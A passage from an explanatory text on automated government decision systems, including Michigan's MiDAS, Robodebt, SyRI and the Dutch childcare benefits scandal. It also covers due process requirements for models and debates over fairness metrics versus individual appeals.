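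Suppose a claimant earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost their job and truthfully reported no income for the other eight weeks. Spreading the income evenly over the quarter gives $500 a week, which makes it look as if the claimant hid $500 in each of those eight weeks.

MiDAS then sent a questionnaire to the person's online account, even if the account was dormant. It recorded a finding of fraud against anyone who did not respond within ten days or who chose certain answers. The claimant had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone who had received $300 a week for eight weeks owed $12,000. The agency could collect the money from wages and tax refunds. It did not explain the facts behind the accusation in its notices, and many people learned of the accusation only after the 30-day deadline for an appeal.

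According to the complaint, the state's auditor general reviewed 22,427 of these findings and determined that over 93% did not involve fraud. WCMU's *State Supreme Court to hear case involving thousands of Michigan residents* (2018) attributes the figure to an internal review. The 93% figure is a false discovery rate, and the false positive rate could have been much lower. If the agency had screened 500,000 honest claimants, the roughly 20,900 false findings would mean a false positive rate of about 4%.

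The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a settlement that made its new practices binding. State law now prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

Getting compensation was harder. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that the plaintiffs had alleged a clear due process violation by claiming that the agency took their property without adequate notice or a prior hearing. But in 2023 the same court ruled for the agency's supervisors. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law. US courts require this proof before holding officials personally liable for damages.

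Other claimants sued the state itself in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages under the state constitution. The state paid $20 million under a settlement announced that October (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022).

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made a similar mistake on a larger scale. It divided people's annual income from tax records evenly among 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits. People received a debt notice if they could not disprove the discrepancy, which sometimes required finding payslips from years earlier. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that income averaging alone could not establish a debt.

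In 2021, the judge who approved a class action settlement found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

### SyRI and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government used System Risk Indication (SyRI) to find possible benefit, tax and labour fraud. SyRI combined records on matters such as work, debts, housing and benefits, and produced reports on people who might deserve investigation. Civil rights groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

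The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found that the law lacked adequate safeguards. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, and it did not have to tell people they were the subject of a risk report. Because officials had used SyRI only in "problem" neighbourhoods, the court also saw a danger of discrimination against poorer people and immigrants. Without the model, nobody could check whether SyRI had discriminated, so the court did not find that it had. It also did not find that the reports were usually wrong.

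In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. From 2013, it used a machine learning model to help choose which applications to check, and the model counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The staff who checked the applications did not know why the model had given someone a high score.

Much of the harm came from how the authority treated parents after the model selected them. Under its interpretation of the law, parents had to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, if they could not document all of their costs, even when only a small part was missing. The country's highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until October 2019, so appeals did not help many families. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

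Only some of these systems used machine learning.

| System | How it produced a score or accusation |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | A secret statistical formula |
| Houston's teacher scores | A secret statistical model of test results |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules, including income averaging |
| Robodebt | A fixed rule, income averaging |
| SyRI | A secret risk model. The government said it did not learn from data, but the court could not verify this |
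| Dutch childcare benefits | Machine learning to choose whom to check, then a fixed repayment rule |

Michigan and Australia falsely accused huge numbers of people without using machine learning. Their rules were simple enough that a claimant could refute an accusation with a few payslips, but the agencies imposed debts without giving people a fair chance to do so.

### What due process requires of a model

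The legal scholar Danielle Citron anticipated many of these problems in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She argued that automated systems blur the line between making rules and applying them. Programmers who translate a policy into code can change it without public notice, as happened when they put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. Officials may miss these changes because they trust the computer too much.

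Citron recommended that systems keep a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that agencies test their software and publish its source code. She also recommended that hearing officers learn how such systems fail and explain why they relied on one. She argued that the *Mathews* test undervalues a challenge to software if judges consider only the person who brings it. Hiring an expert to examine the code can be worthwhile even for a $500 claim, because an error in the code may affect thousands of other people.

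Each traditional element of due process places a demand on an agency that uses a model.

- **Notice:** The agency must tell people what it accuses them of, in a way that reaches them and leaves time to respond. A message to a dormant account does not do this.
- **Reasons:** People need to know which facts led to the result. With a fixed rule, the agency can state the rule and the facts that triggered it. With a learned model, it may need to show how the score would change if certain facts were different.
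- **A hearing:** Someone with the authority to change the decision must consider evidence that the model did not, and be able to examine the calculation as well as the inputs.
- **Correction:** The agency must fix the decision, refund any money and look for other people affected by the same mistake. Houston's district was unwilling to correct even one score promptly.

A phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU data protection law entitled her to an intelligible explanation of which personal data the assessment had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which decides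 how much the person may see.

This arrangement protects people more than *Loomis*, which allowed a secret formula with warnings, and is less disruptive than the Houston ruling, under which an agency might have to stop using a score. It works only if the regulator or court has the expertise to find a mistake.

### Narayanan and Green on the limits of fairness metrics

Narayanan, who co-wrote the fairness textbook, argues that the focus on group disparities has drawn attention away from whether a system works and whether people can challenge it. He asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Even then, one might object to jailing people for crimes they have not committed, or to judging them by a score they cannot contest.

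Hiring software is one of his main examples. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows none has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists tested one tool that rated video interviews and found that digitally adding glasses or a bookshelf to the same video produced much higher scores.

Narayanan thinks that fairness metrics attract researchers because they turn a social problem into a mathematical one. Disparities also trigger people's moral intuitions more readily than inadequate procedures do. Companies and governments have often been willing to correct disparities, but they resist providing explanations and appeals because these require staff, and saving on staff was a major reason to automate. He would use the metrics only to detect possible problems, not as constraints that a model must satisfy.

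He also recommends studying choices that researchers usually take for granted, such as the threshold for detention. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded that even short periods in jail do such serious harm that no existing risk tool can identify people who should be detained. In the formula F / (F + M), F is by their estimate so large that no tool's scores reach the threshold. If they are right, every defendant detained because of a risk score has grounds for complaint, even if the error rates are equal across groups.

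The claim that fairness research displaces better reforms is harder to establish, and Narayanan acknowledges that it is difficult to test. He also credits the movement with some successes, such as pressuring companies to fix discriminatory systems. His argument shows that a bias audit is insufficient, but it does not show that agencies would have provided better appeals if nobody had studied disparities.

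Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects to judging a single decision in isolation. A college that admits students strictly by their grades and test scores treats similar applicants alike, but it reproduces inequalities between their schools. Green calls this approach "formal" fairness and proposes a "substantive" alternative, in which reformers reduce both the inequalities that exist before a decision and the harm to people who receive an unfavourable one.

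Green presents this as an escape from the impossibility proofs. The proofs still apply to any imperfect tool while base rates differ, but his proposals can make the conflict matter less. Reducing earlier inequalities may bring base rates closer together, which shrinks the conflict. Reducing the harm makes each error less serious. If a high score led to a text message about a court date instead of a night in jail, a gap in false positive rates would matter much less. These reforms take time and usually need political support, so in the meantime an agency still has to decide how to treat the people it judges.

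### What individual appeals miss

Defenders of group metrics can reply that some harms are invisible in any individual case. Obermeyer and colleagues audited a health score that left some patients out of extra care, and those patients probably did not know the score existed. Even if a Black patient had appealed, the hospital could have shown that the score had correctly predicted that patient's costs. The injustice became clear only when researchers compared thousands of patients.

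Appeals can also create disparities. In the welfare example, the tool wrongly flagged 2,450 women and 2,450 men for fraud. Suppose 40% of the women and 10% of the men appeal, and all of them win. That leaves 1,470 women and 2,205 men with a false finding of fraud, although the tool's error rates were equal. A similar disparity could arise between people who can afford a lawyer and people who cannot, or between native speakers and recent immigrants. An agency would discover this only by comparing groups after the appeals.

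Appeals can reveal problems that group metrics miss. No statistic can reliably describe how a model treats a group with only one or two members in the test data. But if a member of such a group shows on appeal that the model misread a foreign document, the agency can look for the same mistake in similar cases.

The two approaches often support the same reforms. A model that fits a small group badly gives its members grounds for both kinds of complaint, and better data could address both. Arbitrary predictions are another shared concern. When retrained models split almost evenly on whether to flag a defendant, the true reason for a flag may be which records happened to be in the training sample, and neither the defendant nor a judge could use that reason. An agency could have a person decide such cases, then check whether some groups are referred more often and how they fare.

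The two approaches conflict when an agency equalises error rates by randomising decisions. The bank in the earlier example approved a random third of the group 1 applicants who scored below the high threshold. A rejected applicant who asked for reasons could learn only that they had lost a random draw. Correcting a mistake in their file might not help, and an equally qualified applicant might have been approved.

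A lottery can be a fair way to divide scarce places among people with equal claims, but this one serves only to make two groups' error rates match. An agency that wanted to equalise just one error rate could often use a fixed threshold for each group instead and explain each decision. But some people would then learn that they would have been approved if they had belonged to the other group.
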